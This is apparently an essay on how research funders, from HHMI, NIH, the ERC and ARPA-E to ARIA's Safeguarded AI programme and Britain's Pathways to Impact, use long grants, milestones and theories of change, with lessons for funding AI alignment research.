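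This makes sense because novel work isn't always risky. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren's idea that bacteria cause stomach ulcers was new and contradicted decades of medical opinion, but it was fairly easy to test. They found the bacteria in patients, and Marshall swallowed some and got gastritis. Judah Folkman's research on how tumours grow their own blood vessels was so uncertain and technically difficult that few others would work on it for over a decade. By then, anyone who joined him was taking a risk on an idea that was no longer new. A scientist who moves into an established field also takes a risk without doing anything novel, because she gives up the advantage of her expertise. A funder can therefore support many new topics and still be very cautious.

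### Could the penalty be right?

Funders may be right to penalize risk somewhat, because scientists may overrate both their chances of success and the value of succeeding. Public agencies also have to explain their failures to politicians. And valuable research isn't always risky. When the Human Genome Project began, it was very likely to succeed and widely expected to be important.

Azoulay and Greenblatt looked for signs that the penalty was nevertheless too high. They reasoned that reviewers should be most tolerant when they know least about a project's potential value, as with a new topic or a new scientist. NIH seems to have done the opposite. By most of the measures, the penalty was larger for novel research and early-career scientists, and smaller for members of the National Academy of Sciences. But some of these estimates are imprecise, and only pivoting and standing out were clearly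 penalized more when the research was highly novel.

They also looked at the risky grants that NIH did renew. Patents cited the resulting papers more often than papers from safer grants, which suggests that NIH had set a higher bar for risky work. But patent citations are very uneven, and a few spectacular successes can raise the average, so the risky grants that NIH *almost* renewed might still have been poor investments. The result also reversed for extreme outcomes once they adjusted for how productive the first cycle had been.

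Azoulay and Greenblatt say they found correlations, not causes. They had no access to the proposals, so they inferred a grant's riskiness from the papers that came out of it. A scientist with one excellent paper and one bad one counts as a risk-taker by the first measure, even if she was only careless once. They also couldn't see who had applied for renewal, and they left out grants that produced no papers, which presumably include many of the worst failures. Still, they found the same result with four quite different measures, and it's hard to think of one flaw that would explain all four.

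Their evidence is about renewal decisions, when reviewers look back at early results. It supports the complaint that scientists who take risks are more likely to lose their funding, but we can infer little from it about what would happen if a funder asked for a theory of change at the start.

### Other long or flexible grants

NIH has its own version of HHMI, the Director's Pioneer Award, which pays about $700,000 a year for five years. Nintil also reviews an evaluation of the award's first 35 or so winners, from 2004 to 2006, which had 94 experts rate 1,923 papers rather than relying on citations alone. The experts rated the Pioneers' work slightly below that of HHMI scientists but far above that of similar R01 holders. A weak Pioneer scored about as well as a strong R01 holder. Finalists who had just missed the award scored closer to the R01 holders, but they had started with slightly weaker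 records than the winners, so selection is a problem here too.

The same money spent on ordinary R01 grants would have produced about twice as many papers and more citations in total. A hits-based funder would care instead about the number of extremely influential papers per dollar, which the evaluation didn't calculate.

Of 21 Pioneers asked about their projects for an earlier report, seven had changed what they were working on and six thought their project had failed, so the award does seem to have paid for some risky projects. But 80 percent of the unsuccessful applicants did at least part of what they had proposed anyway, with other grants or no funding, and 24 percent did all of it. Much of the research that the award was supposed to make possible would probably have happened without it.

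Evidence from the European Research Council (ERC) is less encouraging. The ERC gives large five-year grants and says it wants high-risk research. Marginal Revolution's *A new study of the European Research Council* (2022) quotes research by Veugelers, Wang and Stephan, who used the novelty of a scientist's papers as a rough measure of risk. Applicants with a history of risky research were less likely to win, especially early in their careers, even if they had already published very highly cited papers. Winners also didn't take significantly more risks after getting the money. NIH treated risk and novelty very differently, so a measure based on novelty could have missed some risk-taking, but the ERC clearly didn't get the large change it hoped for.

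Ghirelli, Havari and colleagues (2023), in *The Long-Term Causal Effects of Winning an ERC Grant*, dealt with selection better. ERC panels rank the finalists and fund them from the top until the money runs out, so finalists just above and below the cut-off are usually very similar. Ghirelli and colleagues followed people who applied between 2007 and 2013 for up to nine years, and found no significant difference between winners and losers near the cut-off in the number or quality of their papers. The losers had apparently found other funding. When they compared all winners with all losers, before and after the competition, they did find gains in several fields, including chemistry and medicine, mostly among the top-ranked winners. The grants could have really helped the best scientists, or the panels could have been good at recognising who was about to improve.

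The ERC gives long grants, but it selects them partly for a specific project and doesn't provide HHMI's feedback or lenient renewal. This fits the idea that length alone isn't enough. It also fits the earlier research that Ghirelli and colleagues review, in which winning a grant often makes little difference to established scientists in rich countries, who can usually find other money. In the former Soviet Union, where scientists had almost no other funding, a small cash grant had a large effect on how much they published.

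Some supporters of long grants want them to last much longer than five years. Donald Braben, who ran a private programme called Venture Research, has cited Max Planck as someone whose long search for truth the modern grant system couldn't have supported. Ricón disagrees in Nintil's *Fund People, not Projects V*. He argues that Planck took 20 years to find the problem that made him famous, rather than spending them on one problem whose purpose he couldn't explain, and that at each stage he could have told a review panel what he was doing. On this reading, Planck needed a series of funders who would let him change subject, not a single funder who asked no questions for 20 years.

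### Can a funder do this for everyone?

Azoulay and colleagues doubted that HHMI's approach would work on a large scale, because HHMI appoints only exceptional scientists and its feedback takes up a lot of other exceptional scientists' time. The closest thing to a test is the Maximizing Investigators' Research Award (MIRA), which supports a lab's whole research programme. The National Institute of General Medical Sciences (NIGMS), which funds much of NIH's basic biology, created the award. According to the National Academies' *Experimental Approaches to Improving Research Funding Programs* (2024), a MIRA lasts five years, compared with an average of four for the R01, and applicants don't have to name specific goals. They can change direction within the institute's mission, but in return they can hold only one NIGMS grant.

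MIRA is also more forgiving than an R01. NIGMS (2022) reported renewing 86 percent of MIRA grants and 45 percent of R01s. MIRA is no longer only for an elite, either. *Highlights from NIGMS Strategic Plan Outcomes Presentation* (Randolph, 2026) reports that in 2025 MIRA supported more than 70 percent of the institute's scientists with R01-type grants and accounted for over 95 percent of its new awards to early-career scientists.

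The results so far are modestly positive. *NIGMS Director Highlights MIRA Program at Advisory Council* (Robinson-Hamm, 2022) reports that established scientists on MIRA published significantly more papers a year than similar scientists on R01s. Early-career scientists from the first cohorts also published more, but those from later cohorts didn't, perhaps because they hadn't had time. MIRA holders applied for fewer grants elsewhere in NIH, so they may have published more because they spent less time writing applications. NIGMS has shown that a large public agency can stop asking for specific goals without output collapsing, but not that this leads to more breakthroughs, which is the programme's purpose.

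The answer also depends on how a funder measures success. NIH employs some scientists directly, and they don't have to apply for grants. *Comparing the outputs of intramural and extramural grants* found that NIH's grants to outside scientists produced more papers and citations per dollar, while its spending on its own scientists produced more work that influenced later clinical research.

None of these programmes assigned its terms at random, but since 2013 New Zealand's Health Research Council has run a funding lottery among applicants who pass an initial review. *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity* (Barnett, Blakely and colleagues) compared 88 winners and losers of this lottery over an average of nearly four years. This comparison can separate the effect of a grant from the effect of being the sort of person who gets one. But the losers got no grant, so it can't show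 whether a longer or freer grant beats an ordinary one of the same size. The follow-up may also have been too short, since the groups in the HHMI study began to diverge at about four years.

Nobody seems to have run that trial. If the real effect on top papers is the HHMI study's lower estimate of 44 percent, and scientists' output varies as much as it did there, a funder would need only roughly 150 scientists on each kind of grant to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The result would probably take most of a decade.

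## When do milestones and early termination help?

HHMI seeks breakthroughs by funding good scientists and letting them change direction. ARPA-E, a US Department of Energy agency, also seeks breakthroughs, but its staff set technical targets, review every project each quarter and can stop funding. Congress modelled ARPA-E on DARPA, the military research agency that funded the beginnings of the internet, and gave ARPA-E its first money in 2009.

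### How ARPA-E runs a project

ARPA-E hires scientists and engineers as programme directors for about three years. A director spends up to 18 months designing a programme around one technical problem, then funds and supervises perhaps ten teams working on it. The goal of BEEST, a 2010 programme, was electric-car batteries that cost no more than $250 per kilowatt-hour, when the usual cost was $800 to $1,200. Cheaper batteries would increase sales of electric cars, which would reduce oil imports and carbon emissions. ARPA-E wrote this theory of change itself. Applicants mainly had to explain how they would reach the target, with milestones, a timeline and a budget.

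Outside experts score the proposals, but the director decides which ones to recommend, and the head of the agency nearly always agrees. Each winning team then negotiates its milestones with the director, who rates its progress every quarter. A green rating means the project is on track, yellow means it has missed milestones but can recover, and red means it has missed major ones and may not recover. The director can then rewrite the milestones or extend, shrink or end the project.

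Every project also gets an adviser on bringing the technology to market. According to the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017), small companies spun out of university research found this useful, while companies with marketing experience got little from it. The National Academies warned that teams with unproven technology could waste effort on milestones about attracting investors. They suggested making the full market plan optional but still asking teams to describe possible products. This amounts to asking for a brief theory of change without setting milestones for its later steps, though the advice rests on only a handful of case studies.

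### Backing proposals that divide reviewers

ARPA-E collects reviewers' scores but doesn't have to follow them, so *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) could compare the directors' choices with the ones reviewers would have made. It covers 1,216 proposals from 2009 to 2015, of which ARPA-E selected 31 percent. Most had two to four reviews, with scores from 1 to 5. If a director had picked nine proposals for a programme, Goldstein and Kearney counted the nine with the highest average scores as the reviewers' choices. Of the 165 projects that had finished by the end of 2015, 55 percent were not among the reviewers' choices.

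Directors took the scores into account. If they had ignored them, about 69 percent of the projects would have come from below the line. An extra point on a proposal's average score raised its chance of selection by 19 percentage points, compared with 47 if directors had strictly followed the ranking.

Between two proposals with the same average score, directors tended to choose the one that reviewers disagreed about. For example, they would be more likely to fund a proposal with scores of 5, 5 and 2 than one with three 4s. They seem to have been looking for proposals that at least one reviewer strongly supported. When Goldstein and Kearney considered the highest and lowest scores together, an extra point on the highest raised the chance of selection by 16 percentage points, while an extra point on the lowest made no significant difference. The preference for disagreement is less certain,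 because it was no longer significant when the researchers excluded proposals with fewer than three reviews.

Directors also favoured proposals that reviewers called "creative", even when average scores were equal. But Goldstein and Kearney tested fifteen words, and testing that many would produce a result this strong by chance roughly one time in eight.

The projects from below the line did about as well as the others in the short term. They were 5.5 percentage points less likely to have led to a publication and 2.6 points more likely to have led to a patent application, but neither difference was significant. With only 165 projects, these estimates are imprecise, and their true publication rate could be anywhere from 20 points lower to 9 points higher. Projects that a ranking by *lowest* score would have rejected were 14 points less likely to have led to a patent application, so some of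 the hostile reviewers may have noticed a real problem.

Nobody knows how the high-scoring proposals that directors turned down would have done. A project with low review scores had to impress a director to get funded, so its good results suggest that the director's judgement was useful, but not that it was better than the reviewers'. Publications and patents are also only early signs of success. ARPA-E aims to transform the energy system, and it will take decades to find out whether it has.

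Giving staff discretion doesn't guarantee that they will take risks. Franzoni and Veugelers (2025), in *Funding Breakthrough Research. An Update and Research Agenda*, describe a US National Science Foundation programme for risky research whose staff chose projects without outside review between 1990 and 2006. An evaluation found that the programme was very good at producing transformative science, yet staff routinely spent only a small part of the money they were allowed to. ARPA-E's directors may be bolder because they leave after about three years and don't need to build a safe record.

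### Changing projects midway

Directors rated 55 percent of project quarters green, 38 percent yellow and 7 percent red. The National Academies report how those ratings changed from one quarter to the next:

| Rating this quarter | Red next quarter | Yellow next quarter | Green next quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 66% | 29% | 5% |
| Yellow | 8% | 71% | 21% |
| Green | 1% | 21% | 78% |

About a third of ARPA-E projects rated red had a better rating three months later, so one bad quarter was far from conclusive. ARPA-E ended 25 projects early, which is 6 or 11 percent of the total, depending on whether 440 or 234 projects were completed (the National Academies give both figures). Since 39 percent of projects had at least one red quarter, stopping every project at its first red rating would have ended roughly four to seven times as many.

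Some of the recoveries may have come from easier targets. When a team misses a milestone, the director tries to find out why, and may lower the target, move the date or drop the milestone. When a team meets its milestones easily, the director may make the later ones harder. At least 45 percent of projects had a milestone added or deleted, and the share with any change is probably higher because ARPA-E's database often missed changes to existing milestones. These milestones are much less rigid than the ones researchers usually complain about. A team that finds its approach won't work can say so and negotiate a new target, as long as the director believes something is still worth pursuing.

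An earlier study of the same agency, *Know when to fold 'em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020), found that staff changed projects often, especially their timelines, and responded more to poor performance than to strong performance. On average, the changes added $0.2 million and half a year to a project, compared with a typical award of about $2.3 million.

Goldstein and Kearney also found that projects whose budget or timeline ARPA-E had cut were less likely to produce short-term results than projects that ended up the same size without a cut. They conclude that active management reduces the risk of a portfolio, since staff can cut funding to weak projects. But the cuts themselves may explain part of the difference, because a team that plans three years of work and gets two may have little to publish. To separate the two explanations, ARPA-E would have to spare some struggling projects at random.

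There is some evidence that ARPA-E's methods work as a package. In Physics Today's *ARPA–E can't reach the promised land alone*, Goldstein says that start-ups patented at twice the rate after an ARPA-E award, even allowing for other influences on patenting. But this can't show how much the milestones contributed. In *Funding Breakthrough Research*, Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues (2018) suspect that ARPA-E's practices depend on each other, so a funder that copied the quarterly reviews without the expert directors might get much less out of them, though nobody has tested this. In Issues in Science and Technology's *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Intelligible Failure*, the first acting head of ARPA-H, a newer health agency on the same model, worried about creating a "cargo cult" that looked like an ARPA but lacked the substance.

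### Patient investors

Some venture capitalists keep funding struggling companies for longer than others do. *Tolerance for Failure and Corporate Innovation* (Tian and Wang, 2014) measured each investor's failure tolerance as the average time it had funded companies that eventually failed. An investor that stopped funding three such companies after one, two and six years would have a failure tolerance of three years. Among companies that had gone public, those with more tolerant investors had more patents, and later patents cited theirs more often. Tolerance mattered most for companies with a high risk of failure.

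The measure can't distinguish patience from other reasons for continuing to fund a company. An investor might take six years to abandon one because it believes in experiments, has plenty of money, or is slow to notice trouble. Tian and Wang checked whether tolerant investors had simply picked more inventive companies and concluded that this didn't explain their result, but such checks are weaker evidence than randomly assigning investors to companies would be.

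Their sample is a bigger problem for a funder. It includes only companies that went public, and leaves out those that investors supported patiently for years without success. Their result therefore supports the idea that tolerance encourages innovation in companies that survive, but not that investors gain more from it than they lose. The sample also leaves out companies that never found an investor, so the result doesn't address the objection that an investor who promises patience will start fewer risky projects.

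ARPA-E is more like these patient investors than it sounds. It can stop a project after any quarter, but it expands budgets and timelines more often than it cuts them. Tian and Wang's tolerant investors also stop funding eventually. Both kinds of evidence fit a funder that keeps the right to end a project but is slow to use it.

The cost of early tests also affects which projects get started. In *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital* (2018), Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, with Michael Ewens, studied what happened after Amazon began renting out computing power in 2006, which made some kinds of company much cheaper to start. They found that investors responded by giving small sums to more start-ups, supervising them less and abandoning more of them, a strategy known as "spray and pray". It suits businesses whose prospects become clear quickly. Its spread increased the share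 of innovation in such businesses and reduced the share in complex technologies, where a first experiment costs more and reveals less. Alignment funding could shift in the same way if AI agents made tests on existing models very cheap but lowered costs less for research with no obvious first test.

### Safeguarded AI

Britain's agency of this kind, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), began its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple, who has since become much less worried about extinction. ARIA planned to keep a powerful AI in a secure facility and use it to build narrower AI systems for jobs such as running a power grid, with mathematical guarantees that these systems were safe to use. It hoped that successful examples would help persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper" that checked such guarantees.

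ARIA published this reasoning as a programme thesis and divided the work into three technical areas. It replaced the thesis in May 2026. The new version, by Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, describes what happened to each area:

| Original area | Purpose | What ARIA did with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scaffolding | A mathematical language for describing systems and safety requirements, software for storing and checking proofs, and ways for people to review them | Renamed it Tooling, widened its scope and added the £18 million from area 2 |
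| 2. Machine learning | AI that could use these tools, from one new non-profit with an £18 million grant | Cancelled it |
| 3. Applications | Trials in fields such as energy, telecoms and clinical trials | Renumbered it 2 and made cybersecurity its first focus |

ARIA decided on the cancellation around the application deadline of 1 October 2025, and Dalrymple explained it on 28 November in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). He said that every leading AI model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. ARIA had wanted a dedicated team to develop the abilities its tools required, but he now expected AI companies to produce many of them anyway. He told two colleagues that he would probably choose none of the applicants. One of the two colleagues, ARIA's chief technology officer, replied, "What if we just stop it right now?" The chief executive agreed on a call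 soon afterwards.

The decision looks sensible so far. By May 2026 Ammann could point to an Anthropic model that had rebuilt a 16,000-line biology program on its own, a job estimated to take human engineers 2 to 17 weeks. A small non-profit starting in 2026 would have had trouble keeping ahead of models improving at that rate, although writing software isn't the same as proving it safe.

### What the written thesis contributed

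ARIA's machine-learning phase depended on the assumption that AI companies wouldn't develop the necessary abilities soon enough. ARIA nearly stated this in its June 2025 call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), which asked applicants to predict how much progress would come from their own work, while allowing for general improvements in AI. When Dalrymple stopped believing the assumption, it was fairly clear which part of the programme had lost its purpose. The tools still had a purpose, since more capable AI could make better use of them.

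The plan also showed which work the cancellation would disrupt. ARIA had expected the machine-learning team to approve the requirements for the tools in May 2026 and to take over maintaining the tools' code in 2027. Somebody else now has to do this work, and Ammann lists the tools' long-term maintenance among the programme's open questions.

But the thesis didn't prompt anyone to reconsider at the right time. The idea of stopping came up in conversation, and Dalrymple said it hadn't occurred to him that ARIA could abandon the competition so late. He was reacting to a trend over four or five models, some of which were presumably out before ARIA invited bids in June. If ARIA had written down in 2024 how capable ordinary AI models would have to become to make the phase unnecessary, it could have checked before opening the competition and perhaps never opened it.

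ARIA also changed the programme's goal. Ammann writes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with software that is harder to attack. Because ARIA published both theses, anyone can see that it has replaced the last step in its theory of change as well as one in the middle. The new goal may be more realistic, but it's also harder to test. Ammann expects the most important uses of the tools to come from other people after the programme ends in 2027. But she does name assumptions that could fail, including that leading AI models will stay reasonably steerable through 2030.

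### What it cost the bidders

ARIA's flexibility placed a burden on the teams preparing bids. According to the programme's website, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, a first phase funded up to five teams for three and a half months to develop full proposals. If there were five teams, each with three people working full time, which is only a guess, that would be more than four person-years of work. ARIA also let other teams apply at their own expense.

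The bids were demanding. ARIA wanted 30 to 50 pages, with up to 10 on the research and up to 40 on the organisation that would do it, including its legal structure, board, security and long-term finances. Applicants also needed other funders to promise at least £3.6 million if the bid won, and ideally letters from people who had agreed to join. A losing team might reuse its research ideas elsewhere, but its plans for a British non-profit built around this grant would be much less useful.

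Most of this effort would have been wasted anyway, because ARIA intended to choose only one winner from the five funded teams. The cancellation therefore took the prize from one team at most. The larger mistake was probably asking so many people for so much work before checking that the prize was still worth awarding. A shorter first round would have wasted less effort.

Good teams may also be slower to bid for ARIA's next large grant, or might put less effort into their proposals, now that they know ARIA can cancel a grant near the deadline. ARIA could reduce this risk by paying shortlisted teams for their time whether or not it makes an award, and by telling them in advance which events would lead it to cancel.

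ARIA cancelled because an assumption about the rest of the world had failed. No bidder had missed a milestone, and ARIA hadn't yet paid anyone to do the main research. A project's progress reports might never have revealed the failed assumption, since a team could have met every technical target while producing abilities that were about to become cheap.

### When a milestone is informative

ARIA's new cybersecurity projects have much shorter feedback loops. Teams work in eight-week sprints to build software with proofs that a computer can check, and a separate team attacks each finished system. The computer can confirm that a program meets its written requirements, but not that the requirements cover everything an attacker might try, which the attacks help test. An earlier DARPA programme gives some reason to expect success in these tests to matter later. It used the same kind of proof on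 software for real machines, including a helicopter, and the software held up against sustained attack.

A milestone is only useful if early results predict later value. Suppose a funder thinks 20 percent of its projects would eventually be useful. It gives each project a test after the first year, and 40 percent of the useless ones pass. The value of the test then depends on how many of the useful ones pass:

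| Share of useful projects that pass | Chance a project is useful after passing | Chance after failing |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 38% | 0% |
| 50% | 24% | 17% |

The first row could describe testing the deception probe on new examples. Failing this test is conclusive, but passing is much weaker evidence, because the probe may still fail on a larger model or against people trying to fool it. If the probe passes, the funder still shouldn't release the rest of the money as if the main problem were solved.

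The second row is closer to a theory project whose milestone is to prove a theorem within a year. Whether the project meets this milestone barely changes the chance that the work will be useful. A funder that stops projects when they miss it will save money, but it could do nearly as well by stopping projects at random. AI companies face the same difficulty when they judge research by proxy tasks.

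Azoulay and colleagues similarly think ARPA-E's approach only suits programmes that can quantify their goals and track progress on smaller goals along the way. A battery's cost qualifies, but the US BRAIN Initiative's aim of "revolutionizing our understanding of the human brain" probably doesn't. Much alignment research has the second kind of aim. Franzoni and Veugelers add that quick tests and clear milestones are the exception in the natural sciences, where experiments often need expensive equipment and much effort. Cheap tests are easier to find in alignment, because many experiments need only a computer and an existing model. It is harder to know whether their results will hold for future models.

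DARPA's history suggests what may happen when a funder applies milestones more widely. In the 1960s and 1990s it was known for broad calls and for funding good people. Tony Tether, its director from 2001 to 2008, made more use of deadlines after which DARPA would end projects that had missed their targets. During his tenure, the share of DARPA's money going to university researchers fell by half. The deadlines weren't the only cause, since Tether also wanted more research with direct military uses, but they suit university scientists poorly because those scientists are the least likely to know what they will have in a year.

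The funder also has to be able to judge the results. ARPA-E's directors all have research doctorates and talk to their teams at least once a quarter. 70 percent of projects changed director at least once, but the National Academies found no sign that this affected final ratings or early terminations. A new director can presumably pick up a battery project easily, because cost and energy density mean the same thing to everyone. MIRI's work had no such common measures, and even Open Philanthropy's long review of it reached only a tentative verdict.

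Most alignment funders don't have the staff for ARPA-E's kind of supervision. An ARPA-E director usually sets up one programme in three years, which might give ten teams $3 million each. Coefficient Giving expects a new AI grantmaker to direct more than that $30 million in their first year. A grantmaker with so much to spend can check whether a report arrived or a number went up, but will often have to take the researchers' word for what the results mean. This gives researchers good reason to choose milestones they know they can meet.

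A funder can review a project's assumptions about the outside world even when nobody can judge the research itself early. A funder supporting ten years of work on how neural networks learn may gain little from asking for a theorem after twelve months. But they could check every year whether AI companies still train models in roughly the way the theory describes, and whether somebody else has already solved the problem. To do this, they need only a written theory of change and a date to reread it.

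## Can anyone say in advance which research will be useful?

From 2009 to March 2020, Britain's public research councils required applicants to explain how people outside universities might benefit from their work, in a plan called "Pathways to Impact". The councils spent around £3 billion a year on subjects from particle physics to literary theory. Pathways to Impact is probably the closest precedent for requiring a theory of change from every applicant.

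### Pathways to Impact

Applicants wrote two documents, according to the University of Manchester's *Changes to UKRI Pathways to Impact*. An Impact Summary of up to 4,000 characters described who might benefit and how, and a two-page plan set out how the researchers would make that happen. Ulster University's *Impact in UKRI Grant Applications* advised researchers to name particular organisations, show that those organisations wanted the research, and include milestones and costs. A team working on flood forecasts, for example, might have named the Environment Agency as a user and budgeted for two workshops with its staff.

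Most of this concerns how results come to be adopted. Applicants didn't have to predict what they would find, and Research Councils UK's *Pathways to Impact* (2016) told them to keep the plan "flexible". Anyone who could see no use for their work outside universities could use the two pages to explain why.

The councils' main criterion was scientific excellence. Research Councils UK's *Outputs / Dissemination / Impact* told reviewers not to penalise excellent research without an obvious use, provided the applicant gave a good explanation. It also told them to mark down applicants who had given too little thought to possible users, and to give credit for especially strong plans. Bournemouth University (2015) reported that from April 2015 an acceptable plan was a condition of funding. A council could therefore choose a project for its science and then withhold the money until the plan was acceptable.

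Officially, this mostly required applicants to write down a theory, which played a small part in selection. In practice, applicants couldn't tell how much the plans counted. According to guidance that the University of Oxford passed on to its researchers, a well-written plan could decide whether a proposal was funded. Yet UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which took over the councils in 2018, later said the plans had been little help in funding decisions, according to the University of Westminster's *What we know about changes to Impact in UKRI proposals*.

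### Why UKRI dropped the form

UKRI's executive committee decided in December 2019 to scrap both documents to reduce bureaucracy. The news came out through a leaked memo, described in Research Professional News' *Memo reveals plans to scrap Pathways to Impact and Summary Impact statement*, before the official announcement in January 2020. Science|Business reported that researchers would no longer have to "precisely forecast" the benefits of projects with unpredictable results.

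A writer in Research Professional News didn't recognise this description of the old requirement, and the councils' own guidance supports the writer, since it stated that nobody could predict or guarantee impact. UKRI also gave a more flattering reason for the change. According to Anne Sofie Laegran, who ran the impact team in Edinburgh's research office, UKRI thought that after ten years impact had become a core part of the whole application and no longer needed a separate form.

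So UKRI thought the plans had both succeeded and been of little use, and both could be true. If every applicant learns to write a decent plan, reviewers can't use the plans to choose between applicants, but writing one may still help the researchers.

The form's defenders thought the councils would lose this. Kieran Fenby-Hulse, impact manager at Teesside University, wrote that the plans had given researchers a strong incentive to consider the wider effects of their work, and that without them impact might be sidelined. In *Removing pathways to impact could see research lose its way*, Fransman worried that researchers would think less about the process and politics of research.

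But Fenby-Hulse called the plans a "blunt tool" and doubted that they had led to significant benefits that wouldn't have happened anyway. He blamed the focus on single projects, and would rather start from a change society needs and ask what research it would take, much as ARPA-E's directors do. He also cited a 2017 survey in which 35 percent of early-career researchers had never heard of Pathways to Impact, and another 35 percent had heard of it but didn't know what it was. After eight years of compulsory plans, those results make UKRI's claim about a change of culture hard to believe.

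Britain dropped the form but still asked applicants about impact. The University of Cambridge (2020) told its researchers that impact was still among UKRI's assessment criteria, and that they now had to cover it in the main part of the application without any extra pages. According to the University of Bath, the engineering council stopped treating impact as a separate criterion, but its reviewers still considered whether the planned activities suited the project. Two years later, UKRI was consulting on clearer guidance because researchers kept asking how to deal with impact, but it ruled out bringing back the form.

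Nobody seems to have measured whether the plans changed the eventual impact of the research. One council, which funds physics and astronomy, looked into why the plans weren't always producing the activities it had expected, and concluded that researchers needed much clearer information about what a good plan was. A proper comparison would be difficult now. The requirement was national, so there is no obvious group of similar British researchers who went without it, and it ended in the same month that Covid closed most laboratories. The best remaining option may be to compare projects that the councils considered just before and just after April 2015, when an acceptable plan became compulsory, though that would only show the effect of stricter enforcement.

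### Making up impact

Chubb and Watermeyer (2017), in *Artifice or integrity in the marketization of research impact*, interviewed 50 academics in Britain and Australia, where grant applicants had to write a short impact statement. Many described embellishing their predictions, which they called "illusions" and "made up stories". One British professor said, "If I want to do basic science I have to tell you lies." But an Australian lecturer thought that colleagues who told a good story about where their work might lead were using their imaginations rather than lying.

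Aidan Byrne, a former head of the Australian Research Council, replied that only a small number of proposals went too far and that expert reviewers had a sharp sense of what was plausible (Chubb and Watermeyer, 2016, *Impact sensationalism*). Neither side compared impact statements with what the research later achieved.

Interviews like these can show that some academics exaggerate and why they think they do it, but not how many do. *Academics admit feeling pressure to embellish possible impact of research*, published in The Conversation, reports that the interviewees came from two elite, research-intensive universities and that most were in the middle of their careers or later. Even a random sample of 50 would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, and this sample wasn't random. There was also no comparison with other parts of the application, where scientists competing for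 scarce money may exaggerate the scientific importance of their work just as much.

The reasons they gave are more useful to a funder than the numbers would be. They exaggerated because they thought it would help them win. Some of those who had reviewed proposals said impact had never been a deciding factor for them, and others said the opposite, so the councils' assurances about excellence didn't settle the matter. A funder who wants honest theories of change could wait until it has chosen the winners, then ask for the theories before making the first payment. It couldn't use them to choose projects, but it could still find a weak link before spending anything.

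This would matter most for theoretical work. Academics in fields such as theoretical physics felt the most pressure to embellish, and *Instrumentalism and Epistemic Responsibility* (Chubb, 2017) found that attitudes to impact divided roughly between pure and applied research. An alignment researcher who studies the mathematics of learning would probably feel the same pressure, while one who builds probes could simply describe what they are for.

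Several interviewees also thought the question was impossible to answer. One compared it to expecting Columbus to announce that he would discover the West Indies. But a funder might want to know whether anyone will use the results, whether the project will achieve its own goals, or whether the plan has a flaw that would make the results useless even if it did. People may be much better at predicting one of these than another.

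### Tracing innovations back to their sources

In the 1960s two American agencies studied what kind of research leads to useful technology and reached opposite conclusions. In the Defense Department's study, Project Hindsight, teams compared each modern weapon, such as the Lance missile, with the older one it had replaced and listed the science and technology that was new. They then traced each item back to "events", meaning a new idea and the work that first tested it. *Project HINDSIGHT* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969) lists 710 events behind 20 systems.

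Sherwin and Isenson (1967) classified 91 percent of the events as technology and 9 percent as science. Only 0.3 percent, or about two events, came from undirected science, which is research done for no particular purpose. A recognised military need had motivated nearly 95 percent of the events.

These results were awkward for the National Science Foundation (NSF), which exists largely to fund basic research. *Tracing Long-Term Outcomes of Basic Research Using Citation Networks* recounts that the NSF responded by paying for its own study, TRACES. The study followed five technologies back to their origins: the contraceptive pill, the video recorder, the electron microscope, the magnetic materials in early computer memories, and a way of studying unstable molecules by trapping them in frozen gas. About 70 percent of the events it found in their histories were undirected research.

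| | Project Hindsight | TRACES |
|---|---|---|
| Who paid | Defense Department | National Science Foundation |
| What it traced | 20 weapons and other military systems | 5 civilian technologies |
| How far back it went | 1945 | The 1850s |
| Events | 710 | About 340 |
| Share from undirected research | 0.3% | About 70% |
| What it left out | Knowledge that the older weapon already used | Improvements made after the technology first appeared |

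The different time windows explain part of the disagreement. In TRACES, 70 percent of the undirected research had happened at least 20 years before the technology appeared, compared with 38 percent of the research aimed at a purpose. Hindsight went back only about 20 years, so it would have missed most of the undirected research. Hindsight's final report found that some undirected research took 20 years or more to reach a weapon, whereas basic research on an assigned problem took about nine years.

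Of every 100 events in TRACES, about 70 were undirected research, 20 were research with a purpose, and 10 were development. A 20-year window would keep 30 percent of the undirected events (21), 62 percent of the purposeful ones (about 12) and, assuming that development always came late, all 10 development events. The undirected share would then fall from about 70 percent to an estimated 21 out of 43, or just under half.

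Half is still far more than 0.3 percent, so most of the gap must come from something else. Hindsight excluded anything that the old and new weapons had in common, which would rule out most basic physics. Missiles may also depend less on recent science than the pill did. The two studies sorted events by different rules, and each agency got the answer that suited it. Hindsight also counted every event equally, so an advance as important as the transistor would count no more than a small improvement to a torpedo.

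Sherwin and Isenson thought undirected science might well prove useful over 50 years or more, mainly by reaching engineers through textbooks and general theories.

Medical researchers had a similar argument, and their estimates of how much basic research contributed to clinical advances depended heavily on who classified the papers. Comroe and Dripps found that 40 percent of the papers essential to later clinical advances had no clinical aim when they were written. *Is the use of sentient animals in basic research justifiable* reports that a later team, using a revised method, put the share of basic research at between 2 and 21 percent and called the original result "not repeatable, reliable, or valid".

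### What Hindsight found about prediction

The technologies in these studies all succeeded, like Ngo's examples of Newton and Darwin, so the studies can't show how often either kind of research fails. But Hindsight also examined how the successful research came about, and those findings are more relevant to a funder's decision than the percentages are.

They noticed that useful research usually had a practical problem behind it, but they didn't think having an application in mind was enough to predict whether anyone would use the results. They suspected it mattered more whether the scientist and the engineers who needed the knowledge knew about each other. A grantmaker can check this when researchers apply. For the deception probe, she could ask the researchers which developer they have talked to, and then phone that developer.

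The investigators also looked at important scientific contributions from people who weren't recognised experts at the time. In the cases they sampled, other scientists knew about the work and disagreed sharply about whether the approach was good. Each time, the researcher left the group and found funding elsewhere.

Engineers were bad at predicting what they would need. The Defense Department began developing at least three of the systems, including Lance, after assurances that all the necessary science and technology already existed, but about 41 percent of the Lance events happened after development started. The investigators thought the engineers had extrapolated too confidently from their experience. Someone writing a theory of change could make the same mistake by calling a later step "just engineering".

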